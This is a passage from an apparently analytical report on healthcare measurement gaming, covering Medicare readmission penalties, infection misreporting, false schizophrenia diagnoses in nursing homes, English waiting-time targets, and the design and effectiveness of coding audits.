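With all codes, the readmission rate fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster after the law passed than before. With nine codes, it fell 0.54 points a year faster, a 48 per cent smaller change. Over the 30 months before the penalties began, the nine-code estimate amounts to a decline of 1.35 points beyond the earlier trend, from a rate of roughly 20.5 per cent.

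The part that disappeared came from a change in reporting standards and is not evidence of deceit. The jump in diagnoses coincided with the new form, which Medicare introduced for unrelated reasons. The risk score also relies on claims from the previous twelve months and ignores many diagnoses recorded only during the admission itself. A hospital that wanted to game it would have had to record more diagnoses before it knew which patients would later count. Most of the added diagnoses were probably real conditions that had not fitted on the old form, but recording them made care look better than it was.

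It is less clear whether the penalties caused the remaining 1.35 points. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, are exempt from the programme. Their readmissions for the same three conditions fell almost as much, and the difference of 0.18 points was not statistically significant. At hospitals that faced penalties, readmissions fell by 0.54 points more for the three conditions than for conditions without a penalty. But the penalised conditions started with higher readmission rates, so the same proportional improvement would produce a larger fall in points. When Ody and colleagues compared proportional changes, the difference shrank to about 0.25 points and was no longer significant.

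They conclude that the penalties either had no effect or reduced readmissions of every kind, by about half as much as earlier studies had estimated. An effect on all readmissions is plausible in penalised hospitals, where better discharge planning would help patients with any condition, but less so in exempt hospitals, which had no penalty to avoid.

A comparison by age is more favourable to the programme. In *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions*, the readmission rate for pneumonia fell from 19.32 to 16.76 per cent between 2010 and 2015 among people aged 65 and over, but only from 16.96 to 16.67 per cent among those aged 40 to 64, most of whom are not on Medicare. The older group's extra decline was of borderline significance before the penalties began and clearer afterwards. Other Medicare policies also changed in those years, so the penalties may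 not explain all of the extra decline.

Hospitals could also have improved their pneumonia results by coding some of their sickest patients under a different main diagnosis. Until October 2015, the measure left out pneumonia patients whose main diagnosis was sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or aspiration pneumonia (caused by inhaling food or fluid). Buxbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in coding of pneumonia*, tested this by calculating readmissions under the old definition (2.3 million discharges) and under a broader one that included certain sepsis and aspiration cases (3.6 million).

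Readmissions fell faster under the broader definition, by 1.28 points a year between the law and the first penalties, compared with 1.07 points under the old definition. If recoding had produced the decline, they should have fallen less under the broader definition, so recoding into sepsis does not explain the improvement for pneumonia. This is compatible with the result of Ody and colleagues, because extra diagnoses on earlier claims could lower the adjusted rate under either definition.

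MedPAC judges the programme a success, based partly on raw readmission rates, which do not depend on how many other illnesses a hospital records. Across all conditions, the rate of unplanned readmissions fell from 16.7 per cent in 2010 to 15.6 per cent in 2016. MedPAC first reported 15.0 per cent for 2016, but corrected the figure after finding that it had missed readmissions after the end of the fiscal year.

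After 2014, raw rates were fairly stable while adjusted rates kept falling. MedPAC attributes the difference partly to heavier coding and partly to sicker patients, and cites evidence that patients were sicker that does not come from diagnosis codes. Pneumonia admissions per person fell by 21.9 per cent between 2010 and 2017, which suggests that hospitals were treating more of the milder cases as outpatients. Among heart failure patients, the share who went home without any home health care fell from 49.1 to 45.1 per cent, and the share who went to a hospice rose by 1.4 points. If patients were sicker, a stable raw rate would suggest that care had improved.

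This is good evidence that readmissions really declined, but weaker evidence that the penalties caused the decline, because MedPAC's trends have no comparison group and the exempt hospitals improved at a similar pace. A lower readmission rate also does not prove that fewer patients came back, since a hospital can keep a returning patient under observation instead of readmitting them.

MedPAC also checked whether hospitals were harming patients by turning away people who needed to return. Raw death rates for heart failure were rising before the law and kept rising for several years after it, but by 2017 they had returned to their 2011 level. Risk-adjusted deaths fell for every condition, although heavier coding makes that figure look better too.

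Death rates for pneumonia and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease, both seemed to jump in 2017. Hospitals had received new coding advice to classify patients with both an acute chest infection and a flare-up of COPD under COPD. Pneumonia cases fell by 50,000 and COPD cases rose by 71,000. MedPAC suggests that the reclassified patients were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients but more likely to die than other COPD patients, so reclassifying them raised the death rate of both groups. The combined death rate fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.9 per cent.

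### Infections acquired in hospital

In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying extra to treat certain infections unless the hospital reported them as present on admission. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that some hospitals reported more fully at their own cost. In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, Bastani, Goh and Bayati (2019) looked for hospitals that misreported infections in their own favour. They studied urinary infections from catheters and bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes inserted into large veins.

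Bastani and colleagues used differences between states as a check. By 2008, 26 states required hospitals to report harmful events to a state agency, but did not tie payment to these reports. Eight of these states, including New York, Florida and Massachusetts, required at least two of three details that make a false report easier to catch: the patient's record or billing number, a full description of the event, and its cause. They called these eight states strongly regulated and compared them with all the others.

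In Medicare stays from 2009 and 2010, hospitals in strict states reported about 0.5 more hospital-acquired infections per 1,000 stays than hospitals in other states, and about 1.2 fewer infections present on admission, after adjustment for patients' illnesses, past infections and other characteristics. Neither difference would be expected if every hospital reported accurately. Hospitals in strict states give slightly better care by most measures, so they should have had no more hospital-acquired infections than the others. Their staff also have more reason to test for infections present on admission, so they should have reported more of them.

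A simplified version of their model shows how this becomes an estimate of false reports. In either group of states,

rate of infections reported as present on admission = p(1 − ε) + hδ,

where p is the chance that a patient arrives with an infection, and ε is the share of those infections that the hospital misses or wrongly reports as its own. The chance of catching an infection in hospital is h, and δ is the share of those that the hospital reports as present on admission. Suppose that p is the same in both groups of states and that ε is no higher in the strict ones. The accurate reports, p(1 − ε), are then at least as common in the strict states. If the other states still report more infections as present on admission, the excess must come from hδ, the infections that patients caught in hospital.

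The excess was 1.34 per 1,000 stays for urinary infections and 0.23 per 1,000 for bloodstream infections. With about 6.9 million relevant stays a year in the weakly regulated states, this comes to 9,256 and 1,561 cases. The total of 10,817 is 18.5 per cent of the infections that hospitals in those states reported as present on admission. Bastani and colleagues consider this estimate conservative because it assumes that hospitals in the strict states never misreport. They put the cost to Medicare at about $200 million a year, but this figure is very uncertain because $173 million of it comes from bloodstream infections, for which the confidence interval runs from $2.2 million to $989 million.

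The 18.5 per cent figure is correct only if, after the adjustments, patients in both groups of states were equally likely to arrive infected. If there were no false reports, patients in the weakly regulated states would have to be about 23 per cent more likely to arrive with one of these infections to account for the whole excess. That is possible, because the adjustments, though extensive, rely on claims, which are a poor guide to how frail a patient is or whether a catheter was already in place.

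Bastani and colleagues partly answer this objection. Patients who are more prone to infection should also catch more infections in hospital, yet the weakly regulated states reported fewer hospital-acquired infections. Higher patient risk could therefore explain only one of the two differences. The study's broader conclusion, that hospitals in these states either relabel infections or fail to report them, does not require patient risk to be equal across states.

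It does need the assumption about ε, which is also questionable. When staff cannot tell where an infection began, the hospital is supposed to report it as its own. Hospitals under strict oversight may follow this rule more often, and so report as their own some infections that patients brought with them. This would raise their count of hospital-acquired infections and lower their count of infections present on admission, even if no hospital elsewhere made a false claim. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the drop in infections present on admission is more than twice the rise in hospital-acquired ones.

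States may also have adopted strict rules because their hospitals had an infection problem. To account for this, Bastani and colleagues predicted the strictness of each state's rules from its levels of taxation, public spending and labour regulation, which hospital infections should not affect. Reports of hospital-acquired infections were still higher in the strict states. However, taxes and labour laws could be linked to hospital care in other ways, so this check helps but is not conclusive.

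Reviews of patients' charts would be a more direct check, but the two that Bastani and colleagues cite disagree. Meddings and colleagues (2010) reviewed 80 records of catheter infections at the University of Michigan and found that in 18 of them the hospital had wrongly reported the infection as present on admission. Snow and colleagues (2012) reviewed a few hundred records from across the country and found very little misreporting. Both samples were small because these infections are rare and expert reviewers are expensive.

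Some of the misreporting may be unintentional. Hospital staff told Bastani and colleagues that some doctors give antibiotics without first ordering the laboratory culture that would confirm the infection. Nurses are often the first to notice an infection, but coders generally cannot take a diagnosis from nurses' notes. Billing software may also select the better-paid option by default, and that option stands unless the coder changes it. Hospitals have little financial reason to fix these problems, because employing someone to check the codes can cost more than the penalties.

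Bastani and colleagues also cite two studies in which the policy had little effect on true infection rates. The penalty therefore seems to have changed some records without changing care much, though the amount of false reporting remains uncertain. Bastani and colleagues warn that a larger penalty could lead to more relabelling.

### Antipsychotic drugs in nursing homes

Antipsychotic drugs treat schizophrenia, but nursing homes have also used them to sedate residents with dementia, even though the drugs raise these residents' risk of death. Medicare has published each home's rate of antipsychotic use since 2012 and has counted it towards the home's star rating since 2015. The rate excludes residents whom the home reports as having schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome. A home can therefore improve its rating either by giving the drugs to fewer residents or by reporting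 that more residents have schizophrenia.

*Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (March 2026), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), describes homes that deliberately gave residents false diagnoses. It draws on inspections of 40 homes between 2018 and 2021. At one home, staff noticed that many residents were on antipsychotics and began to add schizophrenia to their records. Within a few years the home's reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from more than 80 per cent to 5 per cent because, the director of nursing explained, residents with the diagnosis were not counted in the rate.

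Other homes added schizophrenia diagnoses routinely. Some had software that flagged any resident taking an antipsychotic without one, so that a nurse could add it. A nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to dozens of records in a single day, after a call saying that the drugs were "triggering something". Some homes also made "corrections" to accurate assessments they had already sent to Medicare. At two homes, company officials told staff to add the diagnosis for residents on antipsychotics who had any of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, alcoholism and coma.

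The false diagnoses also defeated other safeguards. A pharmacist must review each resident's drugs every month and question any without a proper reason, but a schizophrenia code supplied one. One medical director diagnosed a 77-year-old without seeing the resident. As in the German maternity wards, the false entry was in the patient's chart itself, but here it did more harm. Staff treated residents with dementia as if they had schizophrenia, and sometimes attributed the symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia without testing for other causes.

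The agency that runs Medicare replied that its own inspectors had found these cases and that it had already dealt with them. It has routinely audited nursing homes' schizophrenia codes since 2023, and since January 2026 it has checked the diagnoses used in the measure against claims.

A national study by Theresa Shireman and colleagues of residents with dementia in 13,000 homes between 2009 and 2018 suggests otherwise. *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2024) reports that the share with an exempting diagnosis rose only from 2.2 per cent to a peak of 2.9 per cent. The share was higher in for-profit homes and fell in non-profit ones, but stayed below 4 per cent in both. Shireman told McKnight's Long-Term Care News (2024) that homes "did not resort to 'making up' diagnoses".

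The two findings are compatible because they concern different homes and probably different points in a resident's stay. The inspector general picked the 40 inspections deliberately, partly because some had already led to citations for false schizophrenia codes, so they show how homes cheated but not how many did. Shireman's study covers most of the country, but its figures are for newly admitted long-stay residents, according to McKnight's. Many of the homes in the inspector general's report added the diagnosis to people who already lived there and were already taking the drugs, and figures for new admissions could miss much of that.

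A national average can also hide cheating concentrated in a few homes. If 100 of 13,000 similar homes raised their share of schizophrenia diagnoses from 2 to 40 per cent, the national share would rise by only 0.3 points. An earlier inspector general report, *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (HHS OIG, 2022), found such concentration. It counted residents whom homes reported as having schizophrenia but who had no such diagnosis in their medical claims for that year or the year before. Their number rose from 6,465 in 2015 to 19,009 in 2019. In 99 homes, they made up at least a fifth of all residents. One home with the top five-star rating reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but only three had a matching claim. Shireman is therefore probably right about the typical home, but her conclusion that homes did not make up diagnoses is too broad.

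Unsupported diagnoses also affect the measure more than the small share of residents who have them would suggest, because so many of those residents take antipsychotics. Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared homes' reports with Medicare claims for about 239,000 long-stay residents in 2018 and 2019. Only 54.8 per cent of the reported schizophrenia diagnoses had a matching claim from the previous year.

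They then looked at cases where both sources showed that a resident was taking an antipsychotic. In 63 per cent of these, the home had reported no exempting diagnosis, so the resident counted against it. In another 16 per cent, the resident was exempt only because of a diagnosis that appeared in the home's report but not in the other source. If Medicare had ignored those diagnoses, about a quarter more cases would have counted against homes. Some of the diagnoses may have been true, since a resident with long-standing schizophrenia might go a year without a claim that lists it, and records from private plans are incomplete.

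Homes' reports of the drugs themselves seem more reliable. Chen and Grabowski found that homes reported 87.8 per cent of the antipsychotic use that appeared in drug claims, and they call the shortfall underreporting. But homes also reported use that had no matching claim, so their total was slightly higher than the claims total (216,385 cases against 211,745, counting each resident once per quarter). *Agreement of Medicare Part D vs. Minimum Data Set* (Huan, Intrator and colleagues, 2024) also reports similar rates of use from the two sources for residents with dementia or psychiatric disorders in 2018, at 34.0 and 34.3 per cent.

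Timing probably explains much of the mismatch for individual residents. Responding to an earlier comparison, an industry representative told McKnight's that a home's assessment covers only the past seven days, whereas drug claims include every prescription. The greater distortion is therefore in the diagnoses that exempt residents, which are harder to check than a filled prescription.

Pharmacy claims also show whether care changed, and homes could not alter them by adding diagnoses. In the inspector general's 2022 figures, which use these claims, the share of long-stay residents aged 65 and over who received antipsychotics fell from 31 per cent in 2011 to 22 per cent in 2019, a drop of under a third. The official rate, which depends on homes' own reports, fell by about two-fifths, from 23.9 per cent in 2011 to 14.1 per cent in 2020, according to the Brown University School of Public Health.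 The periods and the groups of residents differ slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the recorded improvement was real and that false diagnoses exaggerated it. Residents were not necessarily less sedated, however, since the use of anticonvulsants rose over the same years.

### Waiting times in England

From 2001 the English health service gave an annual star rating to each hospital trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals. The ratings depended heavily on targets for waiting times, including maximum waits for planned operations and a four-hour limit in emergency departments. Chief executives of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. The trusts themselves kept the waiting lists and recorded the times.

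Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected evidence of gaming. The National Audit Office had found that nine trusts improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. In spot checks at 41 trusts, the Audit Commission found signs of deliberate misreporting at three and reporting errors at 19. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to meet the target of reaching the most urgent patients within eight minutes.

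Official waiting times in emergency departments could be checked unusually directly, because patients know roughly how long they were there. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 per cent of patients were within the four-hour limit, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said they had spent less than four hours in the department. The 19-point gap is probably too large to be explained by patients misremembering a long and unpleasant wait.

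In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper and colleagues (2010) tested whether England's targets for planned treatment had reduced waiting times. They compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but did not enforce targets in the same way. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland, with no apparent decline in aspects of care that the government watched less closely.

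The comparison with Scotland is good evidence that the targets caused the recorded fall in waiting, but it does not prove that the records were accurate, because falsified English lists would also have widened the gap. The spot checks found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts, which is too few to explain a national improvement if the checks caught most of it. A long wait for an operation is also harder to falsify than a diagnosis, because the patient is still waiting and can complain. The reduction in waits for planned treatment was probably mostly real, but the official emergency figures substantially overstated performance.

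National averages could still miss serious harm in a single service. Bevan and Hood describe an eye hospital that met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 of its patients lost their sight because of the delays.

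## Which audits reduced inflated coding, and at what cost?

A hospital that cares only about money will report a false code if it expects to gain more from the code than it loses in an audit. Suppose that the code adds *g* to the payment and that an audit catches it with probability *p*. The hospital then repays *g* and owes a penalty *F* as well. Its expected gain is

g − p(g + F),

so the false code pays unless *p* is greater than g/(g + F).

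A clawback takes back the money without any penalty, so *F* is zero and the threshold is 1. No audit rate below 100 per cent deters the false code, because a hospital that is caught ends up where honest coding would have left it. If *F* is twice the gain, the threshold falls to one third. Courts can impose a penalty of this size by ordering triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. If auditors catch only 5 per cent of false codes, the penalty has to exceed 19 times the gain. In the example of the woman with pneumonia, the code for severe malnutrition added about $3,377 to the payment, so the penalty would have to exceed about $64,000.

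Audits may also lead a hospital to inflate less without stopping altogether. In the earlier model of effort and inflation, they reduce inflation from w/c₂ to (w − p(w + F))/c₂, where *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the penalty on top of repaying the reward. If the reward *w* is 8, c₂ is 1 and the chance of being caught is 5 per cent, a clawback alone reduces inflation only from 8 to 7.6. Adding a penalty of twice the reward reduces it to 6.8.

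Reviewers sometimes reject true codes, so audits cost honest hospitals money too. If reviewers reject a share *e* of the true codes they check, an honest hospital expects to lose p × e × (g + F) on each true code, which equals e × g at the deterrence threshold. When reviewers wrongly reject one true code in ten, the hospital expects to lose a tenth of what the code is worth, whether Medicare audits every third claim or every hundredth. Rare audits with heavy penalties may be cheaper to run, but they put the whole loss on a few unlucky hospitals. A small hospital might stop recording real conditions that are hard to prove.

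Audits also cost money. *Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2008) treats how much to audit as a choice for a payer whose hospitals can upcode. If each further audit prevents less inflation than the one before, the payer should stop when the next audit would cost more than it saves, which usually means tolerating some false codes.

### Medicare's recovery audits

The most detailed evidence comes from Shi, who studied Medicare's recovery audits using records of 4.5 million audited hospital stays. The study is about audits for unnecessary admissions. The auditors also looked for incorrect codes, but Shi did not measure how much audits reduce false coding.

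Four private firms carry out these audits, each in its own region, and keep 9 to 12.5 per cent of the payments they correct. In 2011 Medicare first allowed them to reclaim payment for patients who had not needed admission. Between 2010 and 2012 the number of audits rose more than sixfold, and the money reclaimed rose from $229 million to $3.15 billion a year. At the peak, the firms audited 4 per cent of all admissions. When they reviewed charts in 2011, they found nothing wrong in 57 per cent of cases, an overpayment in 37 per cent and an underpayment in 6 per cent. Overpaid hospitals returned the money and paid no further penalty, although the firms could refer suspected fraud to the authorities.

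The firms picked claims that looked wrong, so heavily audited hospitals may have differed from others to begin with. Shi therefore compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border between two firms' regions. In 2011, one Oklahoma hospital had 1.44 per cent of its admissions audited, while its neighbours in Kansas averaged 5.42 per cent. Shi also predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rates at other hospitals in its state, so that the hospital's own record could not produce the result. Before 2011, admissions at the more and less audited hospitals had followed similar trends.

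Each additional percentage point of admissions audited in 2011 reduced a hospital's admissions by 1.1 per cent that year and by 1.9 per cent in 2012. Most of the decline was in stays of two days or less, which fell by 4.6 per cent. Shi calculated the savings per hospital up to 2015 in two ways, because in 2014 Medicare offered to refund part of the money if hospitals dropped their appeals.

| Effect per hospital of one extra point audited | If Medicare refunded 68% | If Medicare refunded nothing |
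|---|---|---|
| Medicare's spending on audits | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Payments reclaimed | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| Total savings to Medicare | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar spent on audits | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterred admissions | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' compliance costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

Medicare had judged the programme only by the payments it recovered, and so missed most of the benefit. The programme cost hospitals much more than it cost Medicare. Together, they spent 21 to 26 cents for each dollar Medicare saved. Hospitals did most of their spending in 2011 alone, which suggests they were paying for software and training rather than continual paperwork.

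These estimates have wide margins of error. The average fall in admissions over 2011 to 2015 was 1.5 per cent and not statistically significant. Shi also extrapolates to national savings of $9.28 billion, which could be too high because smaller and rural hospitals responded more than others and are over-represented near the borders.

To find out whether the audits harmed patients, Shi used a 2013 Medicare rule that stopped auditors from challenging the need for a stay if the patient's time in hospital crossed two midnights. A patient who reached the emergency department at 11.30 p.m. would cross the first midnight within half an hour, but one who arrived at 12.30 a.m. would take nearly a full day to reach it. Hospitals therefore faced a higher risk of audit for patients who arrived just after midnight.

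In Florida, hospitals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to admit these later arrivals and 0.7 points more likely to keep them under observation. Among patients of medium severity, admissions fell by as much as 25 per cent, but even these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because the Florida data do not include deaths after discharge, and patients can come to harm without returning. Since hospitals kept the patients but billed for observation, much of Medicare's saving seems to have come from paying less for similar care.

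The hospitals do not seem to have falsified arrival times to avoid audits. Falsification would have produced a cluster of arrivals just before midnight, like the cluster of German birth weights just below the payment thresholds, but Shi found no such cluster. Staff record the time as soon as a patient walks in, so they have little opportunity to change it later.

### Why a clawback worked for admissions

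By the formula at the start of this section, a clawback without a penalty should deter nothing. It deterred unnecessary admissions partly because losing an audit over an admission costs the hospital more than it gained by admitting the patient. Let *R* be the payment for an inpatient stay and *O* the payment for observation, and suppose that both cost the hospital the same. If Medicare takes back the whole of *R*, the hospital has treated the patient for nothing, although it could have earned *O* by choosing observation. Admission brings in more on average only if

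(1 − p)R > O,

which means that *p* must be below 1 − O/R. With *R* at two to three times *O*, as in 2015, the threshold lies between one half and two thirds. A hospital caught with a false complication on a necessary stay usually loses only the difference between two DRG prices, and it keeps what an honest claim would have paid. The threshold for that code is still 1.

Auditors checked an average of only 4 per cent of admissions, so something other than a high overall audit rate must explain why hospitals responded. The risk was higher for short stays, which the auditors targeted. Many admissions were also close decisions. In Shi's model, a hospital weighs the patient's benefit and the payment against the cost of treatment, and admits patients until the next one is barely worth admitting. Even a small expected loss from an audit can change the decision about that patient.

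Some unnecessary admissions were probably honest mistakes that hospitals had little reason to correct while Medicare paid for them. For each additional percentage point of admissions audited, hospitals were 2.2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade software that checks a patient's record against payers' rules. The decline in admissions took about two years to reach its full size, whereas in the studies of fraud enforcement that Shi cites, spending dropped almost at once, as one would expect if providers already knew their claims were false. Admissions stayed lower after Medicare cut back the audits in 2014, perhaps because hospitals kept the software, or because auditors could still review claims up to three years old.

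Shi's return of $24 to $29 per dollar is a poor guide to what audits of deliberately false coding would save, because a hospital spends nothing on treating an invented complication and the decision to report one is not a close medical judgement. Audits might work better against careless coding, such as the software defaults that hospital staff described to Bastani and colleagues, because hospitals can fix those errors without giving up any planned gain.

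### Schizophrenia codes in nursing homes

The nursing-home audits address false diagnoses directly and add a penalty. Since 2016, Medicare's inspectors had been visiting homes to look for false schizophrenia codes. In pilot audits, staff reviewing records found residents who had no comprehensive psychiatric evaluation and others whose occasional symptoms came from dementia, according to CMS's *Updates to the Nursing Home Care Compare Website* (2023). CMS began routine audits in January 2023.

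LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, says the audits are supposed to target homes where unusually many residents were first diagnosed with schizophrenia after they arrived. This is a useful signal because schizophrenia usually begins in early adulthood. But McKnight's reported that CMS did not release its selection criteria, and two consultants said that even a single diagnosis could lead to a review.

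A home selected for audit has to show how a clinician reached each diagnosis, including the symptoms staff observed over time and how the clinician ruled out other causes. LeadingAge warns its members that neither a diagnosis code nor a completed symptom checklist will be enough. This makes false coding much harder to defend, because a home cannot easily produce months of consistent psychiatric notes after the audit letter arrives.

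CMS also lets a home skip the audit by admitting to errors before it begins. LeadingAge New York's *Audit or Admit* sets out the consequences for the home's quality-measure ratings, which form part of its overall star rating:

| Published rating or measure | Home fails the audit | Home admits errors first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall and long-stay quality ratings | One star for six months | Hidden for six months |
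| Short-stay quality rating | Hidden for six months | Still shown |
| Antipsychotic measure | Hidden for 12 months, with minimum points for the last six | Hidden for six months |

A home that fails an audit can also lose one star in its overall rating. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, HHS (2023) explained that treating homes more lightly when they admit errors saves CMS time and encourages them to correct diagnoses quickly. CMS's inspection budget had not increased since 2015, so when a home admitted errors instead of being audited, CMS could check another home.

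The offer works only if homes believe that admitting errors will bring a lighter penalty. A consultant told McKnight's that by August 2024 some homes that had admitted errors said they had received the same penalty as homes that failed the audit. CMS was also rechecking homes that had admitted errors, this time without the option to skip the audit. One home that had failed an early audit still had a one-star rating a year later, although it said it had corrected everything. CMS replied that it restores ratings only after the data show that a home has fixed the problem. That safeguard is reasonable, but homes have less reason to admit errors if they cannot find out what they still have to fix.

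The penalty is larger than a clawback but may still be too small. If false diagnoses gave a home an extra star for three years and it then lost a star for six months after an audit, the home would still have benefited overall. Lost stars may cost some homes money, because several states use antipsychotic rates to set incentive payments. CMS also told the inspector general that its guidance to inspectors includes fines for falsifying an assessment. In its March 2026 report, HHS OIG nevertheless urged CMS to consider heavier fines or faster action against homes that inspectors catch.

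It is not publicly known whether the audits have reduced false diagnoses. LeadingAge could not obtain the number of audits or the failure rate, though it had heard that few homes pass. In 2026 HHS OIG was still asking CMS to publish its findings. A high failure rate could mean that CMS chose the right homes to audit, or that it rejects true diagnoses that are poorly documented. For example, a resident who developed schizophrenia 50 years ago may no longer have records of the original evaluation. Any fall in diagnoses after January 2026 will be harder to credit to the audits, because CMS added a claims check that month that could also explain it.

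Shireman and colleagues recommended focusing on fewer homes, according to McKnight's Senior Living. That fits the 2022 figures from the HHS inspector general, who suggests looking for homes that often revise old assessments to add schizophrenia, and comparing homes with the same owner.

### Audits of private insurers

Medicare checks diagnoses in Medicare Advantage by asking an insurer for the charts of a sample of its members. How much this deters false diagnoses depends heavily on whether Medicare extrapolates the sample's error rate to the insurer's other members. Suppose an insurer has 50,000 members and auditors check 200 of them. If the insurer repays only the errors in the sample, any one false diagnosis has a 0.4 per cent chance of costing it money. If Medicare extrapolates, the insurer can expect to repay roughly everything it gained from false diagnoses, as long as the sample is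 representative and the reviewers catch every error. This brings *p* close to 1, but the insurer still loses nothing beyond its gain. If Medicare audits only some insurers, *p* falls again.

A 2023 rule allowed Medicare to extrapolate for payments from 2018 on. In May 2025, Medicare announced that it would audit every eligible contract each year. That September, in a case brought by the insurer Humana, a federal judge in Texas struck down the 2023 rule because Medicare had changed its reasoning without giving insurers a fair chance to comment. Extrapolation has an uncertain legal basis unless a higher court restores the rule or Medicare replaces it.

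Insurers also object that Medicare sets the value of each diagnosis using traditional Medicare's records, which contain errors too. Suppose that diabetes adds $2,000 to a person's yearly costs, but that a tenth of the people coded with it in traditional Medicare do not have it. Medicare would then value the code at about $1,800, and an insurer that removed all its false diabetes codes would be underpaid by about $200 a year for each member with the disease. The objection to the price is fair, but Medicare could correct the value of the code instead of letting insurers keep payments for false codes.

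Spending on audits has been small compared with the cost of upcoding. Chang and colleagues cite $100.7 million in audit spending in 2023 and an upcoding cost to taxpayers of more than $12 billion a year, though some of that cost probably comes from more complete coding.

### Choosing whom to audit

A payer with a limited budget gains more from its audits if it can find the worst offenders first. Chang and colleagues identify them by estimating how different insurers would code the same people. In their earlier example, the insurer with healthy members inflates its rate by 5 percentage points and the one with sicker members by about 1.7. If both covered a population in which 12 per cent had the disease, the first would report 17 per cent and the second about 13.7 per cent, correctly ranking the first as the worse offender.

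The method predicts how often each insurer would report a disease among the other's members, because a payer cannot observe two insurers coding the same members. To make these predictions, a statistical model estimates how the chance of a diagnosis depends on a member's characteristics and insurer. The payer then ranks insurers by the differences in predicted rates. The best-performing version also gives more weight to members whose characteristics are unusual for their insurer, so that the insurers' weighted populations are more alike.

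Chang and colleagues tested this method on 20 simulated insurers with 500 members each, knowing which insurers cheated most. When the insurers' members differed greatly in health, seven audits chosen by the best version of the method caught 86 per cent of the five worst offenders on average. Choosing insurers with unusual-looking data caught 52 per cent, and choosing at random would catch 35 per cent. Auditing the insurers that received the highest payments did worse than chance overall, because it often picked insurers whose members really were sick. When all the insurers had similar members, the best version did no better than choosing insurers with unusual-looking data.

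The simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions by design. The researchers did not have claims from private insurers, so their test on real data used 37,893 people in traditional Medicare and ranked states by how readily providers diagnosed diabetes. States that ranked higher tended to have more for-profit providers, which are suspected of upcoding more. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29, and the researchers had compared the ranking with 104 characteristics of states. About five of those would pass the usual test of significance by chance. The method may help a payer decide where to look, but there is not yet evidence that it can find real upcoding. Chang and colleagues recommend running it alongside existing audits before anyone acts on its rankings.

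### What made audits effective

The best direct comparison favours checking before payment. Between 2003 and 2017 Medicare spent $7.7 billion on scheduled ambulance rides for dialysis patients, many of whom, according to dozens of lawsuits, did not qualify for them. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2021) compared lawsuits with a requirement for advance approval, using the different dates at which each reached different parts of the country. Advance approval reduced spending much more than civil or criminal cases did, without any detectable harm to patients' health. A company that needs approval first cannot collect money for unjustified rides and keep it until it is caught. Medicare could refuse these rides before anyone provided them, but a hospital chooses most of its diagnosis codes after treatment. The closest equivalent is to review the chart before paying the claim,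 which would be expensive for every stay.

Lawsuits can still deter. Leder-Luis (2023), cited by Shi, found that whistleblower cases prevented $7 of spending for every dollar of settlement. By Shi's own figures, the recovery audits prevented between $2.60 and $8 of spending for every dollar reclaimed. Both methods prevented more spending than they recovered, so a payer should not judge enforcement by the money it collects. The ratios leave out what each method cost to run, so they can't show which is better value.

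The evidence that a failed audit must cost more than the false claim earned is mostly indirect. Shi's audits had no formal penalty, but hospitals lost the full payment for care they had already provided. The nursing-home audits have a penalty but no published results. Lawsuits can bring triple damages, yet they had less effect than advance approval in the ambulance study. This may be because the chance of a lawsuit was small, and under the formula a large penalty has little effect if the provider does not expect to face it.

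Requiring evidence that is hard to invent should also help, as the schizophrenia audits do by asking for a history of symptoms. The only measured effect of such a requirement here is a lower rate of apparent misreporting in states with strict infection-reporting rules, and the comparison between states is imperfect.

Shi describes a Medicare programme that targets providers with high denial rates for intensive reviews and individual training. If they do not improve within three rounds, Medicare may review every claim before paying it. This raises *p* where false claims are most likely and gives providers a reason to improve early. Shi found that admissions stayed low after the audits declined, which suggests that heavy early scrutiny can have a lasting effect, but only if providers respond by changing how they work. A provider that inflates codes deliberately could wait for the scrutiny to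 end.

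## Which changes to the measure reduced inflated coding?

Besides auditing for false entries, a payer can redesign the measure so that a false entry earns less or no longer counts. Medicare has tried several redesigns, and the evidence for them is uneven. When it stopped relying only on nursing homes' own reports, the published figures got worse, as one would expect if homes had been making themselves look better. A new payment formula for private insurers has saved billions by no longer paying for many heavily used codes, but it is too early to tell whether insurers now report fewer false diagnoses. A flat cut to every insurer's scores recovers money but does almost nothing to discourage inflated coding. No good estimate exists of how caps on score growth, or the wider definition of pneumonia in the readmission measure, affected coding.

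### Paying less for codes that are easy to inflate

In the earlier model of effort and inflation, a provider inflates its record up to w/c₂, where *w* is the reward, so halving the payment for a code halves the inflation, and a code that pays nothing isn't inflated. Dafny found that hospitals coded more complications where the extra payment for them rose, so reducing that payment should reduce this coding. The reduction may be small, since Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that hospitals' coding had become much less sensitive to prices after 2007.

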